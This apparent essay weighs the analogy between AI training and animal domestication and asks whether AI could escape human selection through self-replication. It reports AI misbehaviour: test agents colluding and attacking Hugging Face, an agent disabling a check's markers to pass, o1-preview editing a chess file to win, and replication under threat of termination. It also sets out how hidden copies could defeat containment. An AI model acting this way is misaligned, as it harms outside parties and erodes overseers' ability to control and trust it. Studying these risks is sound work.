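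The essay claims two advantages for gradient descent over breeding. Gradient descent makes much more precise corrections, and a language model can learn what people mean by human welfare, whereas no dog genome contains such a concept. The essay accepts that a model may understand a value without acting on it, but argues that training can at least partly connect the two. For instance, a model can learn to recognise that a distressed user holds an irrational belief and to question that belief gently.

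The author admits that a superintelligent dog might still be dangerous, because it could decide to replace people with owners it liked better. Training also has effects with no obvious parallel in dogs or people. In some experiments, models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

Developers can reward only what they can measure, so the essay is too optimistic when it claims that they can select for any behaviour they like. A member of MIRI's staff used the tiger to illustrate the problem. Its orange coat is conspicuous to humans but hides it well from deer, which cannot easily tell orange from green. Because selection depended on what deer could see, the tiger could vary in a way that they could not detect. An AI model might likewise pass every test but differ from what its developers wanted in some way they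 did not test.

Another participant in the same discussion objected that this makes training seem more arbitrary than it is. Many possible models would pass any given set of tests, but gradient descent tends to find the simpler ones, so the number of bad possibilities does not show how likely they are. The hard part is choosing training data for which the simplest solution is also the one developers want. This describes the problem better but doesn't make it easy. A breeder who wanted friendly guard dogs would get a poor result if the simplest way for the dogs to pass the tests was to be friendly to everyone.

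### A change of circumstances after training

The discussion that Gillen began also includes a direct argument that natural selection is the better comparison. For most of human history, people could do little to change their surroundings, and their desires usually led them to reproduce. Technology then gave them many new ways to satisfy those desires. An AI system might go through a similar change if it moved from answering questions to having a real opportunity to seize power. It might then find ways to satisfy its preferences that were unavailable in training, and no longer need human approval.

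On this argument, developers cannot test for such a change in advance. They could increase a system's power gradually, but the system may wait until it has enough to succeed, like a general planning a coup. They could also stage a false opportunity to seize power, but a capable system might not believe it was real. Breeding seems to have no close parallel to this problem, because a breeder can usually observe an animal in conditions much like those it will live in.

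Such a change would be a serious problem, but it is no reason to reject the comparison with breeding. The argument is about what happens after training, and domestic animals also meet new circumstances. House cats living without owners kill large numbers of birds, and pigs thrive after escaping from farms. Breeding suited these animals to life with people but did not guarantee how they would behave elsewhere.

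The claim that tests must fail is also too strong. A low-stakes test can reveal a careless or impulsive system even if it misses a patient one. Its results are weaker evidence about what the system would do with much more power, and developers have no past case of a system with that much power to check them against.

### Domestication as a model for value alignment

The philosopher Luise Müller proposes domestication as a model for value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. She sees living with animals as the original version of this problem. People share homes and workplaces with dogs, which have minds very different from ours and cannot take moral responsibility for what they do.

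Müller contrasts this with attempts to build "moral machines", which she thinks face a dilemma. A full moral agent can question the rules it follows and help to change them, which she believes AI systems cannot do. A machine that only applies rules is possible, but people still have to decide what the rules should be. She argues that a machine of this kind is often good enough. A guide dog follows human rules reliably without understanding or agreeing with them, and she calls the equivalent ability in a machine "moral competence".

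Under her proposal, people should set the rules for AI systems and answer for any damage the systems cause, as owners do for their animals. The rules should be stricter for systems that act more independently or that serve vulnerable users, such as people with dementia. Governments already ban people from keeping some dangerous animals, and she thinks they might have to ban some AI systems for the same reason. The one large moral difference she sees is that AI systems, unlike animals, have no interests of their own, so people may give them all the burdens of cooperation and keep the benefits.

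Müller's account of who should be responsible for AI is sensible and does not depend on whether training resembles breeding, but it is less convincing as evidence that people can make AI safe. She takes her examples from species that people domesticated and leaves out the many that stayed wild. She also assumes that each AI agent works within a limited domain, which was more realistic when GPT-3 was a leading language model than it is for today's general-purpose agents. No developer could compensate people for a global catastrophe the way an owner can pay for a dog bite.

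### Do AI systems want anything?

Dogs have desires that breeders can shape, but it is disputed whether AI systems have anything similar. Boudry thinks much of the confusion comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. In his view, evolved animals have lasting drives that apply in all circumstances and involve a sense of self and an urge to survive, while AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets that involve neither. He thinks a language model has no desires beyond what people have programmed into it, and will stay idle indefinitely if nobody gives it a task.

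Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that people have mistaken intuitions about AI because every intelligence they had known before came from biological evolution. He does not include the survival of an individual AI system among the things developers select for. He adds that a single "system" may consist of dozens of models that each perform a brief task and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual to have a drive to survive.

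Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth's wings that mimic something else help the moth's genes spread. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable from misleading a user, so Boudry says it produces only the appearance of deception, though he accepts that this can be worrying enough. His argument is weaker for training. If a model misleads the people or software scoring its work and gets a high score, the next update makes similar behaviour more likely, whether or not the model has any interest in its own survival.

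The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, argues that talking about AI "motivations" helps people predict what systems will do. Dennett gives a similar reason for taking the intentional stance. Boudry replies that the group has missed a point made by Séb Krier of Google, who questions whether a single AI system must have one coherent set of drives. Predictions can be useful without settling that question, just as a player can predict a chess program's next move without deciding whether it wants to win.

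In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares had given a more specific reason to expect AI systems to want things. To finish a long task, a system must notice obstacles and find ways round them while continuing towards the same result. He regards this persistence as a kind of wanting, defined only by how the system behaves, and adds that the system need not want what it was trained to pursue. One participant in the discussion accepted that language models seem to have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless people add a prompt or software designed to create them. Developers now do this routinely when they build agents.

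A reader of Boudry's essay replied similarly that agents now pursue goals for about an hour and that this period doubles roughly every seven months. Both figures are out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

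A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction it made in March, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

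The trend supports part of Soares's argument, since systems can now pursue a target through far more steps than they could two years ago. It doesn't show that they have goals that outlast the task, which is what Boudry means by an animal's drives. A model could in principle complete a month-long project without having any preference about what happens afterward.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that even goals tied to a task can cause harm. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. This aim fits Boudry's description of a narrow goal better than it fits a drive to survive or dominate, but the agents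 still attacked an outside company to pursue it. Longer tasks may give agents more opportunities to do this kind of damage, even if Boudry is right that they want nothing once the task is over.

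## Could AI systems escape human selection, and would suppressing them breed resistance?

A dog that attacks a neighbour is dangerous, but dogs become feral only when they breed outside human control. By the same standard, an AI system would become feral if it began making working copies of itself that no person had decided to make. In "Evolvable AI", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that this could happen soon.

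### From breeders to ecosystems

The paper calls AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It presents the breeder scenario, in which humans control the copying, as less worrying than the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does and whatever spreads best becomes common. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, claims that selfish replication then "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

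Some of their evidence comes from Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself into free memory, and he let the computer make occasional copying errors. The programs competed for memory and processing time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure was for rapid copying, and programs became shorter because short ones took less time to copy.

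The programs then evolved behaviours that nobody had designed. Some lost their copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. One of these parasites was only 45 instructions long. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* adds that some programs began to cooperate, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that cheats then invaded the cooperators.

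Tierra is good evidence about what happens once programs replicate and vary without supervision, but not about how likely AI systems are to start doing so, because Ray's first program could already copy itself.

Müller and his co-authors think that some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has a language model write a modified version, which joins the archive if it works. Because the agents write code, a better agent can also be better at producing its successors. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

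Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose SWE-bench and the system's other benchmark, so people still decide what counts as success. No agent has reproduced outside the experiment. He is right that this makes the Darwin Gödel Machine a case of breeding. But Zhang's team reported that one agent got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool results by disabling the markers the check relied on. Even a breeder who controls every copy may select for a way to pass the test without the trait it was meant to measure.

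### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published "Domesticated, not feral", a commentary Boudry condensed from his essay, with a response from the three authors. The two sides disagree more about how much control humans now have than about evolution.

One disagreement is about how many people do the selecting. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and his co-authors argue that users, hobbyists and competitors then all influence which versions spread, which they think makes the process closer to ecology than to husbandry. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may favour skill at attack.

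Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without any central plan. He adds that breeders with different goals make it less likely that all AI systems will develop in the same dangerous direction. If criminals breed a harmful system, he thinks the harm comes from their purposes, not from blind evolution.

This is a reasonable account of who is choosing, but it does not show that anyone is in control. The owner of a vicious dog can stop it from mating, whereas a developer that regrets publishing a model cannot retrieve the copies. Published models still differ from feral animals in that people have to obtain them, run them and pay for the computers.

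The two sides also disagree about how far people can rely on a system's visible behaviour, which is all that dog breeders had to go on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that such testing is poor at finding rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be

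(0.999)^3,000 ≈ 5 per cent

so the testers could be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But at a rate of one in 2,000, the system would pass all the tests 22 per cent of the time, and it would then fail about 500 times in a million tasks. Dog breeders face the same problem on a much smaller scale. One dog's hidden flaw endangers the people around it, while every copy of a model has the same flaw.

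The third disagreement is about deception. "Evolvable AI" claims that current models already show skill at deceiving and have hidden triggers that survive safety training. These triggers are cues, such as a particular phrase, that set off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. Boudry complains that the paper cites nothing for this, and suggests that models are mostly continuing a story, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might write. For deception to evolve by natural selection, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers retrain the systems they catch deceiving.

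In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. When they trained a similar model against examples of its bad behaviour, it sometimes learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. The researchers planted the triggers, so the experiment does not show that deception arises by itself. But it weakens Boudry's reassurance about retraining, because developers can only correct deception they detect, and the correction may teach a model to hide it better.

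Both sides accept that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich write that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger to human societies if they were superintelligent and competed in a truly Darwinian way. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. He objects to the other side's use of the precautionary principle, because excessive caution about nuclear power and genetically modified crops has also caused deaths, but he would support the ban anyway.

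They differ much more about what would happen next. Boudry expects a long contest without a final winner, as with computer viruses, and points out that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. That offers limited reassurance, because the first strain of myxoma virus in Australia killed nearly all the rabbits it infected, even though the virus did not exterminate them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes the opposing view as the claim that any efficient replicator will eventually take resources vital to human survival. If that is the intended claim, it goes too far, because defenders might keep such a replicator rare, and the argument doesn't show that they would fail.

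### When would containment breed resistance?

*Evolvable AI* compares containing AI to using antibiotics, arguing that a control measure that is not completely effective "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". In 2012, *Embodied artificial evolution* had already proposed kill switches for evolving machines and warned that evolution might find solutions the machines' designers had not foreseen.

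An incomplete measure has this effect only if the target copies itself, the copies differ in heritable ways that affect whether they escape, and the measure leaves some of them running. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI system are running on other people's computers, and ten have a change that hides them from a search. The search removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but none of the hidden ones.

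| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| After the first search | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After regrowth to 10,000 | 9,090 | 910 | 9% |
| After the second search | 91 | 910 | 91% |

The first search removes almost 99 per cent of all copies, and the second removes about 90 per cent of those left. The third removes less than 10 per cent of the remainder, because nearly all of those copies are hidden. If all 10,000 copies were identical, the tenth search would work as well as the first. The survivors would have escaped by luck, like polioviruses that persist in children vaccinators did not reach. The claim in "Evolvable AI" is therefore too general, although it would be right about a population that varied in this way.

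### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench in April 2025. RepliBench tests the abilities a model would need to replicate, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying its own parameters and staying in operation. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

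The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Current models are much more capable than the ones it tested.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves under pressure in two situations. In one, the agent had a heavy workload and could legitimately make a limited number of copies to handle it. In the other, it faced termination. Many models never succeeded in the second, harder situation, and those that did scored worse on a measure of excessive copying.

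In October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of self-replication on cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. A model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security obstacles.

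If small models kept improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026. They also expected any such replicator to spread slowly, doubling in number over days. A population that doubled every three days would still grow from one copy to about a thousand in a month if nobody removed any. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that, according to Anthropic, no fully autonomous replicator exists yet.

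Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the tests did not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran somewhere other than the television boxes. Even if they are right, the results are evidence that models can do many of the separate tasks involved.

"Evolvable AI", published in April, accepted that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. In the same team's July reply, Müller and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI systems have "already achieved self-replication without explicit prompting", and cite two preprints, one of them published after the April paper. The two papers may differ partly because they define self-replication differently. A model that makes a single working copy in a laboratory has replicated, but resistance requires a population that keeps copying itself after people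 have started trying to remove it.

### Would a population grow, and would it vary?

Copies also have to appear faster than they disappear. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard model of population growth to AI systems. In each round of attempts to add new agents, a population of *N* agents changes on average by

*N*(κ*p* − μ)

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of agents a success adds for each existing agent, and μ (mu) is the share of agents lost. The population grows only if *p* is greater than μ/κ. If defenders remove a fifth of the agents each round and a success adds two per agent, attempts must succeed more than 10 per cent of the time.

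The size of the population makes no difference to this threshold when agents work alone, but when they cooperate, a large group may succeed more often than a small one. Suppose ten agents succeed 5 per cent of the time and a thousand succeed 15 per cent. The small group then shrinks by 10 per cent a round and the large one grows by 10 per cent, although the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

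Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a few agents cannot establish that a large population is safe. They propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measure how ability grows with it. In their model, a population below the critical size declines by itself, so defenders would not need to find the last copy, unlike hunters, who must find the last goat on an island. They call the model a toy, and it assumes that computers never run short and that larger populations are no easier to detect.

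A growing population of identical copies would not evolve resistance. File copying makes few errors, so most variation would have to come from the agents or the people who modify them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that an agent could also pass on its instructions, stored memories, tools and code. They cite an agent that revises several of these during a single run. If it then copied itself, the copy could inherit the revisions, which is much closer to heritable variation than copying a fixed model.

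AI agents could also evade a measure without selection. Unlike a bacterium, which cannot work out why an antibiotic is killing its neighbours, an agent may notice that something has blocked it, try another route and leave a note for the others. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the biologist Rob Brooks compares the reuse of computer code to bacteria borrowing resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might also predict which code it needed and look for it. Containment could then fail much faster than the example of the two searches suggests, because the ordinary copies could learn to hide before anyone removed them.

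AI systems would most easily meet the condition of incomplete removal. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers. But Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator spread across household devices would have no central shut-off point, and people could download a published model again after a successful clean-up. Unlike doctors, defenders can sometimes repair a security flaw on many machines at once. They could also combine several barriers, as doctors combine tuberculosis drugs, provided that no single trick defeats them all.

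As of late 2026, copying has been partly demonstrated, agents can vary in heritable ways, and removal would probably be incomplete. No known population of AI systems combines all three outside human control. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore a warning about what could follow an escape, but it describes current systems poorly.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest real event so far to the scenario in "Evolvable AI". The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and moved to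 contain them.

A reader of Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* described the agents' conduct as functional self-preservation and replication. The agents did act without authority and in large numbers, but an unauthorised attack is not reproduction, just as a dog that escapes for an afternoon and kills sheep has not founded a feral population.

Crawley and Tanaka do count the incident as population growth, because agents recruited AI systems that were already running. This definition is reasonable for their purposes, since a recruit adds as much to the group's abilities as a new copy would. But OpenAI had started the agents for its test. Such recruitment has to stop once it has recruited every agent that people have started, and it creates no descendants that inherit whatever made the recruiters successful.

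The incident is more troubling as evidence about containment. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate shared what they learned, and the company took days to recognise the result as their work. If the agents had been able to set up new copies on outside machines, those copies would have had a week's head start.

### Does the breeder still do the choosing?

People could also lose control of AI's development without any system escaping. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

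Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, so errors in how the models judge their own contribution would affect the result. The figure also comes from one company, and nobody outside it has confirmed the number. The rise is large enough that moderate errors would not remove it, but the exact share deserves little confidence.

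Even an accurate figure would measure who does the work, not who chooses. A landowner who leaves the daily care of his cattle to a stockman is still the breeder if he decides which bulls to keep. Likewise, Anthropic's staff still control selection as long as they decide what Claude's successors should be like and which of them to release.

People would have less control over selection if they relied on AI systems to write the tests, run them and summarise the results. They could still reject any model, but their choices would depend on other models' reports. For example, people who saw only the scores would have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled the check.

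*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare an AI system that generates and selects its own variants with ordinary Darwinian evolution and with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired. When learning works well enough, Lamarckian evolution adapts faster than Darwinian evolution, and evolution directed by the system itself is faster still. Such a system can also influence how fast it improves. The paper warns that this could make AI hard to monitor, particularly if its evaluations are flawed, and suggests limiting autonomous search or suspending self-improvement when necessary. These results come from a model and don't show how close any company is to such a process.

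Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. This is already impossible for models whose parameters anyone can download, although governments could still restrict self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh make the more practical proposal that developers of powerful agents keep records of each version's ancestry, including changes to its instructions, memory and tools, and be able to revoke any version. Developers would also forbid agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. A developer that found a dangerous trait could then trace which other versions had inherited it and withdraw them, if they were all still on computers it controlled.

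## Does the record still apply when the controlled party is the more intelligent one?

Humans have been the more intelligent party in every case so far, both when they bred cattle and when they lost control of toads, rabbits and bacteria. The record therefore has no example of the situation that worries many AI researchers most, in which the controlled party is more intelligent than the people trying to control it.

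In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives physical reasons to think that AI systems could become much more intelligent than people. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse, and people can copy or edit what it has learned. The human brain is therefore unlikely to be the upper limit on intelligence, although speed and intelligence are not the same.

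Nature offers a few cases of a simpler creature controlling a more intelligent one. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, gave the example of a baby controlling its mother, and suggested building something like a maternal instinct into AI systems. In both cases natural selection produced the effect over a very long time. Rabies viruses descend from ones that happened to change their hosts' behaviour in useful ways, and mothers descend from women who looked after their babies. People would have to produce a similar result in AI deliberately and much faster.

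### Did breeders select for controllability?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think domestication worked because the animals never became intelligent enough to threaten human control. As Boudry reports their argument in "Evolvable AI", breeders selected for superficial traits, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which made no difference to control, but developers will select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

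The claim that breeders did not select for controllability is wrong, because tameness makes animals easier to control. The Siberian researchers selected their foxes only for tameness, and many dog breeders selected for it too. Even according to the HUN-REN Centre's summary of the paper, thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable. A caption on the same page has the narrower claim that breeders selected for traits that do not affect human control of reproduction. But tameness affects that too, because calm animals are easier to pen and more likely to breed in captivity.

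The claim about AI is harder to dismiss, because breeders have rarely tried to make an animal as intelligent as possible, and no breed has come close to matching its breeder. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to want AI that is docile and obedient as well as capable, but that leaves open whether developers can keep getting all three traits together.

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once. For two traits, it gives

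change in controllability = (*V* × *s*) + (*C* × *a*)

- *V* is the heritable variation in controllability.
- *s* is how strongly the breeder selects for controllability.
- *a* is how strongly the breeder selects for ability.
- *C*, the genetic covariance, measures how far the two traits go together. It is negative if more able individuals tend to be harder to control.

If, for example, *V* is 1, *s* is 0.2, *C* is −0.3 and *a* is 0.5, controllability still rises by 0.05 a round, because direct selection for it outweighs the side effect of selecting for ability. If competition doubles *a* to 1, controllability falls by 0.1 a round, even though the breeder selects for it as strongly as before. AI developers face the same problem when they try to improve two things at once, although training an AI system is not breeding.

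In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which would make *C* negative, but they give no measurements. In sheepdogs *C* may be positive, since a dog that learns quickly also learns commands quickly. The same is probably true of weak AI systems, which have to understand an instruction before they can follow it. *C* could become negative in systems able to mislead the people who check them, so a good record with weaker systems would not settle whether these can be controlled.

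People have usually been able to breed or train an animal to be calm, and to outwit it if that failed. A zoo can keep an untamed tiger because the tiger cannot work out how to open the lock. If AI systems could find a way past every lock, people would have to rely entirely on the systems' dispositions, which would need to be much more dependable than a dog's.

### Is a chess program a fair test?

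Boudry replies that becoming more capable does not make a system want to escape control. Chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any human, but they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The gap in ability at chess is certainly large. The best programs have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest that any human has reached, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 700-point advantage should score an average of

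1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) ≈ 0.98

points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

How much this tells us about other AI systems depends on what else they can do. Carlsmith is concerned about systems with three properties. They outperform people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make plans using a model of the world. They also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their model represents with reasonable accuracy what they could gain from power over people. A chess program plans very well, but only about pieces and squares. It doesn't represent its operator or the computer it runs on, so it cannot plan to stop someone from switching it off.

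In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, asked language models to beat a strong chess program and let them act outside the game by running commands on the computer that hosted it. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, altered the file that recorded the position of the pieces. They were trying to win as instructed, and nothing suggests that they were aiming to dominate anyone. But they got round the rules using general computer skills that developers had given them for other work.

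Chess programs are therefore good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce a desire for power, but poor evidence about systems whose model of the world includes their operators. Carlsmith's worry is based on instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a desire.

### The second species argument

In another comparison with animals, humans are in the position of the animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) sets it out in three steps:

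1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with superior abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control of the future, which will lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that chimpanzees have not flicked humanity's off switch because humans can foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system could do this much better than humans can.

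Carlsmith sums the argument up as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans". He finds this a useful way to convey the worry briefly, but calls the argument very far from airtight. His 2021 report points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. AI Impacts adds that elephants do not seem to dominate moths. Even humans have only limited control over mice, which they have removed from some islands but not from cities.

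These examples show that a more intelligent species does not always control a less intelligent one. Intelligence could plausibly bring control only above a threshold that humans passed and chimpanzees did not. But humans would then be the only species above it, and we cannot tell from one case which of their many unusual features mattered.

Culture is one possible explanation for human dominance. Boudry and Friederich attribute that dominance mainly to collective intelligence, and Carlsmith notes that a lone human without any education might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This weakens the first step of the argument if "cognitive abilities" means the power of an individual brain. It gives little reassurance about AI, though, because AI systems could also have shared knowledge and cooperation. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and many copies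 of one system can work together.

A more important difference, according to Carlsmith, is that people can control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of human ancestors. The comparison with breeding is most useful here, because chimpanzees would have been in a much better position if they could have chosen which early humans had children. Carlsmith adds that people's control over the process may still not be enough.

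### Toads and bacteria did not need intelligence

Toads and bacteria escaped control without being intelligent, and people could draw two quite different conclusions about AI from that.

On one reading, control fails because of fast reproduction rather than intelligence, as it did with toads and bacteria. People should then worry less about how intelligent an AI system is and more about whether it can copy itself. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that robots able to evolve could do serious harm with only the intelligence of animals, particularly if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. This reading does not imply that AI is safe, but it suggests that people could control a very intelligent system by preventing it from copying itself.

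That conclusion assumes that people can control a system's copying however intelligent the system is. This was a safe assumption for cattle, which cannot forge the records farmers use to choose a bull. An AI system that could break into computers, earn money or persuade an employee to help might use those abilities to get itself copied. Müller and colleagues similarly think that deception could give AI systems leverage over people and eventually help the systems replicate.

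On the other reading, if creatures without intelligence were already hard to control, adding intelligence can only make control harder. Carlsmith compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up even though it isn't trying to spread. A system that was trying to spread, and was more intelligent than the people containing it, would be a much worse problem.

Intelligence makes both cooperation and resistance easier, so its effect on control depends on what the intelligent party wants. A shepherd can direct a dog from across a valley because the dog can learn, while nobody can train a bacterium or make a deal with one. The claim that a more intelligent system is harder to control assumes that its aims conflict with people's and that nothing else changes as it becomes more intelligent, and either assumption could be false.

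Among animals, intelligence has also tended to come with slow reproduction. People have much more power over the survival of chimpanzees and elephants than over that of rats, partly because the more intelligent species take years to replace each animal that dies. Software need not have this weakness, because a more capable model can still be copied quickly. An AI system could reproduce as fast as a bacterium and be more intelligent than an ape, and there is no animal example of how hard that combination would be to control.

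### When the controller cannot stop

People can also lose control over something that never resists them, by coming to depend on it. Irish farmers in the 1840s decided which potatoes to plant and when to dig them up, but much of the population had little else to eat. When a disease destroyed the crop several years in a row, about a million people died. African herders likewise had power over their animals but depended on them when rinderpest struck in the 1890s.

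The dependence often goes both ways. Modern maize can hardly reproduce without farmers, because its seeds stay attached to the cob. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sweeter sugar beet or stronger cannabis. Boudry answers that people did the choosing, as they did with floppy-eared spaniels. He is right that the plants had no motives, but farmers still depend on the crop, whether or not anyone attributes a purpose to it.

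People could come to depend on AI in the same way. *Pan-Evo* gives the example of a car that notices its own worn brakes and drives itself to be repaired. It suggests that if machines took over enough mental work, natural selection might stop maintaining the parts of the human brain that did that work, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous. This could take thousands of generations.

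Skills can disappear much faster than genes. A hospital that has relied on AI for 20 years may have no staff who remember how to work without it. Its managers could still switch the system off, but patients might die if they did, so the off switch would give them much less control than it appears to.

### Could humans and AI become one unit?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote that a merger between people and AI was probably the best case, because two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have considered such a merger in evolutionary terms, proposing that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual" (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025).

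Rainey and Hochberg use the origin of complex cells as their model. Two ancient microbes began to live together, and their descendants became so dependent on each other that they could no longer reproduce separately. One gave rise to the cell nucleus and the other to the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. In the human version, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom people meet and what jobs they get.

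Becoming dependent on each other would not be enough. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that human–AI combinations would themselves have to vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, which are Lewontin's conditions applied to the pair. He describes three possible routes:

- AI systems persist without reproducing and change which people do well. Today's language models broadly fit this description, but it does not by itself produce a new individual.
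- AI systems reproduce independently and form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents.

The third route works through inherited AI systems rather than genes. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey's 2023 paper, describes a hypothetical society in which each child receives an AI system copied from those its parents used. If families with some kinds of AI had more surviving children, selection would act on the family and its AI together.

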